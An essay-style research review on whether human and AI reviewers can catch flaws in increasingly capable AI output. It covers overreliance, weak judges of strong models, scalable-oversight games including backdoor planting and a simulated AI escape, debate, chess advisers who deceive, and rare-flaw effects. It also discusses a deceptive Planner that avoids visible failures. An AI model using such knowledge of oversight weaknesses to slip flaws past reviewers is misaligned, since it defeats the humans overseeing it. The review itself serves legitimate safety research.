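*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people decide first, or delaying the AI's recommendation, reduced blind acceptance more reliably than explanations did. Explanations helped only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. However, three similar methods failed to reduce the AI's influence when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. People may also resist such methods. In their review of earlier work, Ghosh and colleagues note that the methods that reduced overreliance most were often those people found most frustrating.

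Having people answer before they see the AI's answer probably works best when they are confident in their own view. Recchia's freelancers gave their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. Jones's participants also answered first, and the assistant easily changed their minds on questions they had felt unsure about.

Recording a reviewer's verdict before they see the AI's answer can be useful even if they later change it. An organisation can use these records to find cases where the reviewer first disagreed with the AI, and send those cases to someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

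## Whether detection falls as the AI outstrips the reviewer

When AI models review other models' answers, they catch fewer errors if a stronger model wrote the answers. There is less evidence on people, because most experiments that vary the gap in ability use a weaker model as a stand-in for the human reviewer. The gap may hardly matter if a program can check every step, as it can with a formal mathematical proof.

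### Harder questions for the same people

One way to widen the gap between AI and reviewer is to have people check answers to harder questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) used sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong. Participants marked AI answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure.

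Participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*. They did better than participants in most of the experiments described so far, but they may have marked some of the other wrong answers "unsure" rather than "incorrect".

People could tell which questions were hard, and the AI made more mistakes on those, but people didn't reject more of its answers to them. This trend is more worrying than the average. Suppose a reviewer approves 70 of every 100 answers, however hard the questions are. If 10 of the 100 answers to easy questions are wrong, all 70 approved answers could be right. If 60 of the 100 answers to hard questions are wrong, only 40 are right, so at least 30 of the 70 approved answers must be wrong.

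People reliably caught errors in sums only when the sums were easy, but they did so for a wider range of anagrams. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can check the answer "acknowledgements" by counting letters. So the answer to a very hard question can still be easy to check.

Most participants weren't experts, and the newest model was GPT-4. The experiment also varied how hard the questions were for people, which is different from varying how capable the AI is. The researchers found that early models often failed to give a usable answer, while GPT-4 almost always gave one, right or wrong, so reviewers had fewer obvious warnings with the stronger model.

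### Errors made by stronger models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's ability directly. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15, so weak models judged strong models' answers and vice versa.

The judges caught substantially fewer wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Harder problems mostly made the judges reject more right answers, and had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. So even if strong models fail mainly on hard problems, that probably doesn't explain the whole decline, and their errors may be more convincing in themselves.

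More capable judges were generally better, but not always. Judges improved steadily with their own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but extra ability made little difference on easy ones. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a filter than a much smaller model, because neither removed many errors. This weakens the case that better assistants will keep detection high as planners improve.

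Stronger models' explanations may also be less useful to a reviewer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three AI raters judge answers with and without the accompanying explanations. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. A model's score is the raters' average accuracy with the explanation, counting each group equally. A rater that approves everything therefore scores 50%, however often the model is right.

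Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, and the most accurate tended to get the lowest scores. OLMo2-7B, a small model that made many mistakes, often got the highest. Most of the difference came from wrong answers, where reviewers most need help.

Training on preferences between answers seemed to make a model's explanations less helpful for catching wrong answers. One small model's explanations led raters to reject 72% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they would otherwise have accepted, but only 60% after preference training. Wen and colleagues found a similar result with human reviewers.

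Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. Explanations didn't help the students, who judged 84% of the answers correctly without them and 81% with them. The AI raters agreed moderately well with the students, but only the AI raters compared all seven models. Kirchner's experiment is still the best evidence from human reviewers that detection falls as the AI outstrips the reviewer. In it, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging a highly trained model's solutions.

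### Putting a number on the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues tried to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds for a given gap in ability. They used four games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker, with AI models rather than people playing both roles.

Each model received two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as attacker, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and the attacker's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

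1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer who is 400 points behind has a chance of about 9%.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena. They expected the ratings to be flat for models too weak to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line with ability, and flatten again once models play so well that extra ability no longer helps.

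The slope of the middle part determines how much a gap in general ability changes the overseer's chance of winning. If an attacker evenly matched with the overseer gains 100 points of general ability, then with a slope of 0.5 its rating in the game rises by 50 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 43%. With a slope of 2, the attacker's rating rises by 200 points and the overseer's chance falls to 24%.

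| Game | What the overseer does | Who gains more from extra ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden malicious change in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

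The last column describes a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers the 400 points. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The estimates assume the best number of steps for each game.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. The 14 models differed by only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The Debate result is no better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The attackers were also ordinary models told to deceive.

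In *Backdoor Code*, stronger attackers won more often because they more often wrote a malicious change that worked. Overseers were about as likely to spot a working change whether a strong or a weak model had written it, so their overall success fell without any clear fall in detection. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhou and Xu's result, because the planted changes were simple and often obvious to people, whereas the wrong answers in *Variation in Verification* were the models' natural mistakes.

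### Stronger advisers and stronger opponents

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weak judges that had help from strong models. The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater or adviser and four models of different strengths as judges, on nine sets of questions.

A single adviser that could choose which answer to defend was about equally convincing whether it chose the correct answer or the incorrect one. The judges therefore did well when the adviser was correct and badly when it was incorrect. When a second model argued the other side, they noticed incorrect choices much more often, but they also rejected more correct choices.

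Debate didn't help every judge. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than when it answered alone, and it did worse on questions without a hidden source text. Two stronger judges gained little or nothing on those questions. A reviewer may therefore need a certain level of ability to benefit from a debate.

When Kenton and colleagues then made the debaters stronger but kept the same judge, the judge became slightly more accurate. The improvement was clearest when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. The optimists would predict this, since a stronger debater that hides an error also faces a stronger opponent. But the effect was much weaker than in earlier work that used only stories.

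Experiments with model judges may also underestimate how much debate helps people, since Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not. They also cite evidence that larger models in the Claude family are more persuasive, which could help whichever side is wrong. Without an opponent to expose the AI's errors, people may do no better than if they simply deferred to a model that knows more than they do, as *Confirmation bias* found.

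### Chess, where superhuman planners already exist

Chess programs have been better than any person for decades, and researchers can use a strong one to determine whether a move was good. They can therefore study AI planners that are much stronger than the people reviewing them and still know which moves were flawed.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four grandmasters could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, then picked positions that illustrated each one. The grandmasters chose moves in these positions, saw AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, then tried new positions that used the same ideas.

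The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44% after they saw AlphaZero's moves. Each grandmaster tried only 12 to 16 positions per test, so together they went from about 13 correct out of 52 to 24. No group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of positions may have been easier.

One chess position shows how understanding a move differs from finding it. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated when the pawn did. This lured the pawn forward and weakened the defences around the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile in one continuation. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which looks like the same plan without a wasted move but doesn't lure the pawn forward. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move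 clever.

This result is encouraging for the optimists and partly answers Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, because an expert who couldn't find the plan could follow it once someone showed the reasoning. But the experiment didn't test the hard part of reviewing, which is rejecting a bad move that comes with an equally impressive explanation. Every move the grandmasters studied came from AlphaZero playing its best. The researchers had also discarded ideas that they couldn't teach to another AI, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

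Even after the lesson, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies. A reviewer of plans might similarly understand an unusual proposal but reject it because it breaks a rule that normally works.

*Deception Chess*, a series of games on the forum LessWrong, included bad advice on purpose. In the first game, a player advised by three people faced the chess program Komodo 12. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make the player lose, and the player didn't know which was which. This is much closer to reviewing plans from an untrusted AI, because the player has to decide whose explanation to believe before seeing how the move turns out.

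A single game can't provide a detection rate, though, and its result doesn't show how many bad suggestions the player rejected. It is also unclear how good the player should be. Someone who barely knows the rules seems an unfair stand-in for an expert reviewer, but today's experts may understand the problem of aligning a superintelligence about as poorly as that player understands the game.

An adviser is also much harder to judge from one move than from a whole game. Suppose one adviser is slightly better than another, and each of 30 moves reveals a little of the difference along with a lot of random variation. Over the game, the difference grows 30-fold, but the random variation grows only by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. An observer who could tell the two apart with a d′ of 1.53 after a whole game would therefore have a d′ of only 0.28 after one move. If a single blunder decides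 the game, however, most moves reveal nothing and one reveals almost everything. A reviewer who approves each small step of a plan could face either problem.

Researchers could combine the strengths of both chess studies by showing players moves and explanations from programs of different skill levels, making half of the moves subtly bad, and counting how many good and bad moves the players reject. This would measure whether detection falls as the programs get further ahead of the players, well beyond the point where any person could find the right move.

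### When a program can check the work

Some tasks are far easier to check than to do. Zhou, Xu and colleagues give the example of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. This can be extremely hard, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3,233, no matter how capable the person or AI that suggested the factors.

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a fairly small program can check every step. Suppose an AI system produces a Lean proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

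Nobody would have to understand the proof to know that the theorem follows. But people would still have to verify that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. Roughly speaking, the conjecture has this form:

There is a number C such that, for every starting wave, the later wave's size is at most C times the starting wave's size.

The two sizes are measured in particular ways, and the difficulty lies in finding one C that works for every wave. Now suppose somebody changes the order of the words:

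For every starting wave, there is a number C such that the later wave's size is at most C times the starting wave's size.

This is almost trivial, because C can now differ for each wave. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement. A reviewer therefore has to read the statement carefully, along with the definitions of terms such as "wave" and "size". They also have to confirm that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

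Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, and it doesn't get harder as the AI gets better at mathematics. People can still make mistakes, as Kaufman's programmers approved about half of the wrong assertions they saw, even though each was a single line of code. But mathematicians have known the local smoothing conjecture for 35 years, so many people can say exactly what its statement should be.

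Most plans don't have a checker like this. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but whether a plan works also depends on whether the assumptions are true. A plan to stop an epidemic relies on facts about the disease, how people will respond and whether suppliers will deliver. Nobody can write all of that down as a set of rules. With a formal model of the world like the one davidad proposes, a program could check more of the plan, but people would still have to judge whether the model was accurate.

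The goal of a new plan is just as hard to write down, as in Wentworth's examples of the refrigerator and the C code, and nobody has spent 35 years working it out. A program can check parts of many plans, such as whether the costs add up or whether code meets its specification. Reviewers could then spend their time on the remaining parts, where a more capable Planner also has the greatest advantage over them.

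## What changes between a laboratory task and a superhuman plan

None of these experiments gives a detection rate that applies to a superhuman plan. Reviewers of such a plan would probably have more time, expertise and help than most participants had, which should help them detect more flaws. But they would also encounter flaws less often, and some flaws might be beyond any person's understanding, so the detection rate could also be expected to fall. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

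### Time, expertise and stakes

Most participants had minutes, while an organisation could spend weeks on an important plan. The extra time probably helps. According to *SeRe* (2026), Thompson and Wagner found that, among 3,126 open-source projects, those with more thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities. This is only a correlation, and careful teams may also write better code.

An important plan would also be much longer than the laboratory tasks. At Fagan's pace of 125 lines an hour, a reviewer working 40 hours a week reads 15,000 lines in three weeks. If the plan came with 100,000 lines of code, the reviewer would have to read almost seven times as fast to finish in that time.

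Expertise should help too. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent defects that beginners did. But a plan may rely on a branch of science that the Planner has just discovered, in which there are no human experts.

The low stakes of most experiments probably made people careless. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more in a serious case. Most participants also lacked a good AI critic, and the best current critics find about three-quarters of the security flaws in real code changes. An organisation could fix these problems with money, so laboratory detection rates may underestimate how many flaws it would find.

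### Whether reviewers expect a flaw

People find more flaws when they know what kind to look for. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code with two vulnerabilities. Without special instructions, 3% found one and 21% found the other. Among those told to look for security problems, the figures were about 46% and 62%.

Participants in the experiments on AI often had a warning of this kind. Researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, and being in a study about checking AI work also suggests that some of it needs correcting. Someone who approves plans every day may have stopped expecting problems. An organisation can warn its reviewers too, but only about the dangers it has thought of.

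The Planner's reputation could also discourage reviewers from objecting. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports an experiment in which education experts corrected deliberately inaccurate scores for student work. When a score was too harsh, labelling it as AI-produced left the experts' final marks 22% further from the correct one. When a score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The researchers attribute over half of the effect to experts crediting the AI with greater ability and responsibility. A Planner with a superhuman record would get more of this credit than the mediocre assistants used in most experiments. Recchia and colleagues worry that even a highly trained judge may assume that a model known to be extremely competent is right in the case at hand.

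### Flaws that hardly ever occur

Experimenters often put flaws in about half of their material, but a good Planner would err much less often. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 search task in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The table shows how often people missed the target, and what would happen to 1,000 plans if reviewers missed flaws at the same rates.

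| Share with a target | Targets missed | Flawed plans in 1,000 | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The approved plans still become safer as the Planner improves. But when the Planner errs 50 times less often, the number of flawed plans approved falls only by a factor of about 12, because the reviewers have become worse at catching them.

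Specialists at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory. They missed 12% of the cancers there, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one radiologist in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six, so none was impossible to recognise.

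The clinic differed from the laboratory in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Higher stakes probably don't explain it. The radiologists thought the patients in the clinic were real, so if stakes alone made people careful, the radiologists should have missed fewer cancers there.

A type of flaw can also be rare even when flaws in general are not. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had also had less practice with the rarest items, as would a reviewer facing a kind of mistake that no Planner had made before.

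People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and this seems to be mostly because they become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professional searchers showed no clear advantage over novices.

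This leniency is often sensible. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is flawed, and a reviewer catches 60% of flawed plans but also rejects 10% of sound ones. Then only about one in 170 rejections is correct. A reviewer who keeps rejecting sound plans will come under pressure to reject fewer, even if the one flawed plan would be a disaster.

The effect might be smaller for plans, for several reasons. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, and reviewers of plans seldom find out. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that the published average may be too high. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. Finding a shape in a picture is also different from finding a mistake in an argument.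 None of the experiments on plans varied how often the plans were flawed.

The closest evidence about AI comes from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, in which a mock AI drew boxes around letters it had supposedly identified as targets. As the AI became more accurate, people became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

Organisations could counter the effect by planting flawed plans among the real ones. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, and telling people afterwards whether they had found them, improved detection of the real targets without raising false alarms. But when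 there were two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind the researchers planted more often. Planted flaws would therefore do little to help reviewers find kinds of mistakes that nobody had anticipated.

Paying people more for rare targets also helps, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

### How much a rational reviewer would check

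A reviewer may also check less because checking has become less worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who weighs the time spent checking a draft against the cost of letting a flaw through. Write q for the chance that the draft is flawed, κ for the average number of minutes it takes to find a flaw, R for the minutes needed to repair it and c for the cost, in minutes, of missing it. Checking stops being worthwhile when the chance of a flaw falls below

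q† = κ / (c − R).

Above that level, the best amount of time to spend checking is κ × ln(q / q†) minutes, and the chance that a flaw gets through is q† however good the AI is.

Suppose a flaw takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. The reviewer should then stop looking when the chance of a remaining flaw falls to q†, which is about 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes for a draft that starts with a 10% chance of a flaw and about 4 minutes for one that starts with a 2% chance. A better AI that lowers the starting chance from 10% to 2% therefore saves the reviewer about eight minutes per draft, but the approved work is no safer.

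In Lijo's model, if a missed flaw would do a thousand times as much harm, the reviewer should spend about 39 minutes on the second draft instead of 4, and flaws then get through about a thousandth as often. This is encouraging for high-stakes work, but it depends on Lijo's assumption that anyone who looks for long enough will find the flaw. That assumption is reasonable for Lijo's example, a wrong figure in a brief, but it fails for a flaw the reviewer can't recognise.

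Reviewers can also misjudge how reliable the Planner is. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment used one AI model and no people, so it only illustrates how misplaced trust could lead reviewers to miss errors.

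### Adding more reviewers

Most experiments measure one person at a time, but several people would review an important plan. If each reviewer catches 40% of flaws and their misses are independent, the probability that five reviewers all miss a given flaw is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so together they would catch about 92%.

Now suppose that none of them can recognise 30% of the flaws. To catch 40% overall, each must catch 57% of the remaining 70%. Five reviewers then catch

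0.7 × (1 − 0.43⁵) = 69%.

| Reviewers | All misses independent | 30% of flaws unrecognisable to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% |
| 10 | 99% | just under 70% |

No number of reviewers can get past 70%. An experiment with one reviewer can't distinguish the two columns, since both start at 40%. With two reviewers, the columns differ by only seven points, so a small study could easily miss the ceiling.

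The calculation also assumes that one objection is enough to stop a plan. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans, and those mistakes are independent, five reviewers will stop 41% of sound plans. Requiring a majority to object would stop fewer than 1% of sound plans, but with independent misses it would also catch only 32% of the flaws, fewer than one reviewer working alone. To benefit from several reviewers, an organisation therefore has to investigate objections that most of them don't share.

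The evidence on extra reviewers is mixed. Thompson and Wagner found that the number of reviewers made little difference to a project's vulnerabilities. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search for rare targets reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another.

Reviewers with different weaknesses should help more. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four AI models at spotting AI-generated images of legal evidence. The correlations between the models' successes and failures ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 would mean they were right and wrong on exactly the same images. The correlations between people and individual models were only 0.26 to 0.34. People may be especially useful for noticing omissions, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found AI judges of medical notes are particularly poor at catching. In the experiment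 on AI-drafted patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of the time.

But even when people and today's AI models overlook different flaws, both can still be limited by what anyone knows. Using a mix of reviewers removes the 70% ceiling only if at least one of them can recognise each flaw.

### Flaws that survive earlier checks

The flaws in a Planner's finished plan are disproportionately ones that are hard to see, because training will have removed many of the mistakes that raters notice, and AI critics will have caught others.

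As a plan improves, a reviewer can catch a smaller share of its remaining flaws, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same. Suppose a plan starts with 100 flaws, and a reviewer would catch 90% of the 60 easy ones and 10% of the 40 hard ones, or 58% overall. If an earlier check catches the same share of each kind, it leaves 6 easy flaws and 36 hard ones. The reviewer would catch only 9 of those 42, or 21%. After a second such check, the reviewer would catch 11% of the remaining flaws.

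The 58% measured for this reviewer on fresh flaws would be a far too optimistic estimate for a finished plan. An estimate can also be too pessimistic, because some experiments use flaws that earlier checks missed. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave AI agents security flaws that had already reached real software, so people might catch a larger share of a Planner's unfiltered mistakes than of these flaws.

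Choosing the best of many proposals, as in Drexler's design, can make the problem worse. A plan that leaves out a serious drawback looks better than an equally good plan that lists it. Reviewers who can't see the omission will tend to pick the flawed plan, and the more proposals the Planner offers, the more likely at least one is to have such a flaw.

Experimenters select flaws as well, since they can count only those that somebody, or some program, can identify. If a share u of a Planner's flaws is beyond everyone, and reviewers catch a share D of the rest, the real detection rate is

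(1 − u) × D.

Experiments usually measure how often reviewers catch flaws that human experts can identify. If a reviewer catches 60% of those flaws but none of the ones experts can't identify, the reviewer would catch 42% of all flaws when experts can't identify 30% of them, and 12% when experts can't identify 80%. The share that experts can't identify is probably close to zero for ordinary errands, but it could be more than half for the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind. Chess is one of the few areas where experimenters could measure how often people catch these flaws, because chess engines can find mistakes that human experts miss.

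### Which findings are likely to transfer

A finding is more likely to transfer if the reason for it would still apply to a superhuman plan. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in most of the experiments because a flaw that someone hasn't noticed can't make them less confident. The same is true of a superhuman plan, so an organisation shouldn't treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that a plan is safe. Learning about past mistakes may not fix the problem. Dissanayake's participants were barely less confident after seeing their first-round results, averaging 4.09 out of 5 compared with 4.17 before. Confidence was a better guide among judges of debates about hidden stories, whose most confident verdicts were usually right.

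Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. They would help only with flaws that reviewers overlook, not with flaws they fail to recognise.

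Visible failures should also help people find flaws in superhuman plans. Dissanayake's participants readily noticed defects when the automatic checks failed, because people can see a failed check without already suspecting a problem. This supports testing a plan at each small step, although a deceptive Planner would try to avoid causing a visible failure.

No single detection rate from laboratory tasks carries over to a superhuman plan, because rates vary widely even between small, familiar tasks. Within Dissanayake's experiment, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which the researchers hadn't foreseen when they piloted the tasks. People distrusted 13% of flawed plans for everyday errands but rejected roughly 90% of incorrect plans for stacking blocks. An average of these rates wouldn't predict how often people would detect flaws in a plan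 unlike any of the tasks.

### Whether the experiments still set limits

A pessimist can reply that we don't need an exact rate. If people miss half of the flaws in a short program, they will surely miss at least half of the flaws in a plan they can't fully understand, so the detection rate in the experiments is an upper limit for such plans.

This argument works only if the experiment was at least as easy as the real task in every respect. Most experiments weren't, because participants had little time or expertise. The argument is stronger when the participants had both time and expertise. Evans's radiologists were specialists doing their usual job, and they missed 30% of cancers that their colleagues could recognise. Huang's specialists, who checked reports in their own fields, missed at least 27% of the planted errors. These results are good evidence that one expert's approval isn't enough.

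They set no such limit on a team. Together, the developers at Bosch found nearly all of the flaws when they used the better reading method. That is a fair reason for optimism, but the developers were checking familiar software, not a superhuman plan.

The experiments are more useful for ruling out review methods than for showing that one will work on a superhuman plan. A method that fails when the flaws are ordinary and the right answers are known is unlikely to work on something harder. Recchia and colleagues propose that any method should at least beat accepting the answer of an AI that is usually right. When they published their results, they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who only heard a leading model argue for its chosen answer. Passing such a test would show only that a method works on flaws somebody can already identify,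 but an organisation has no reason to trust approvals from a method that can't pass it.
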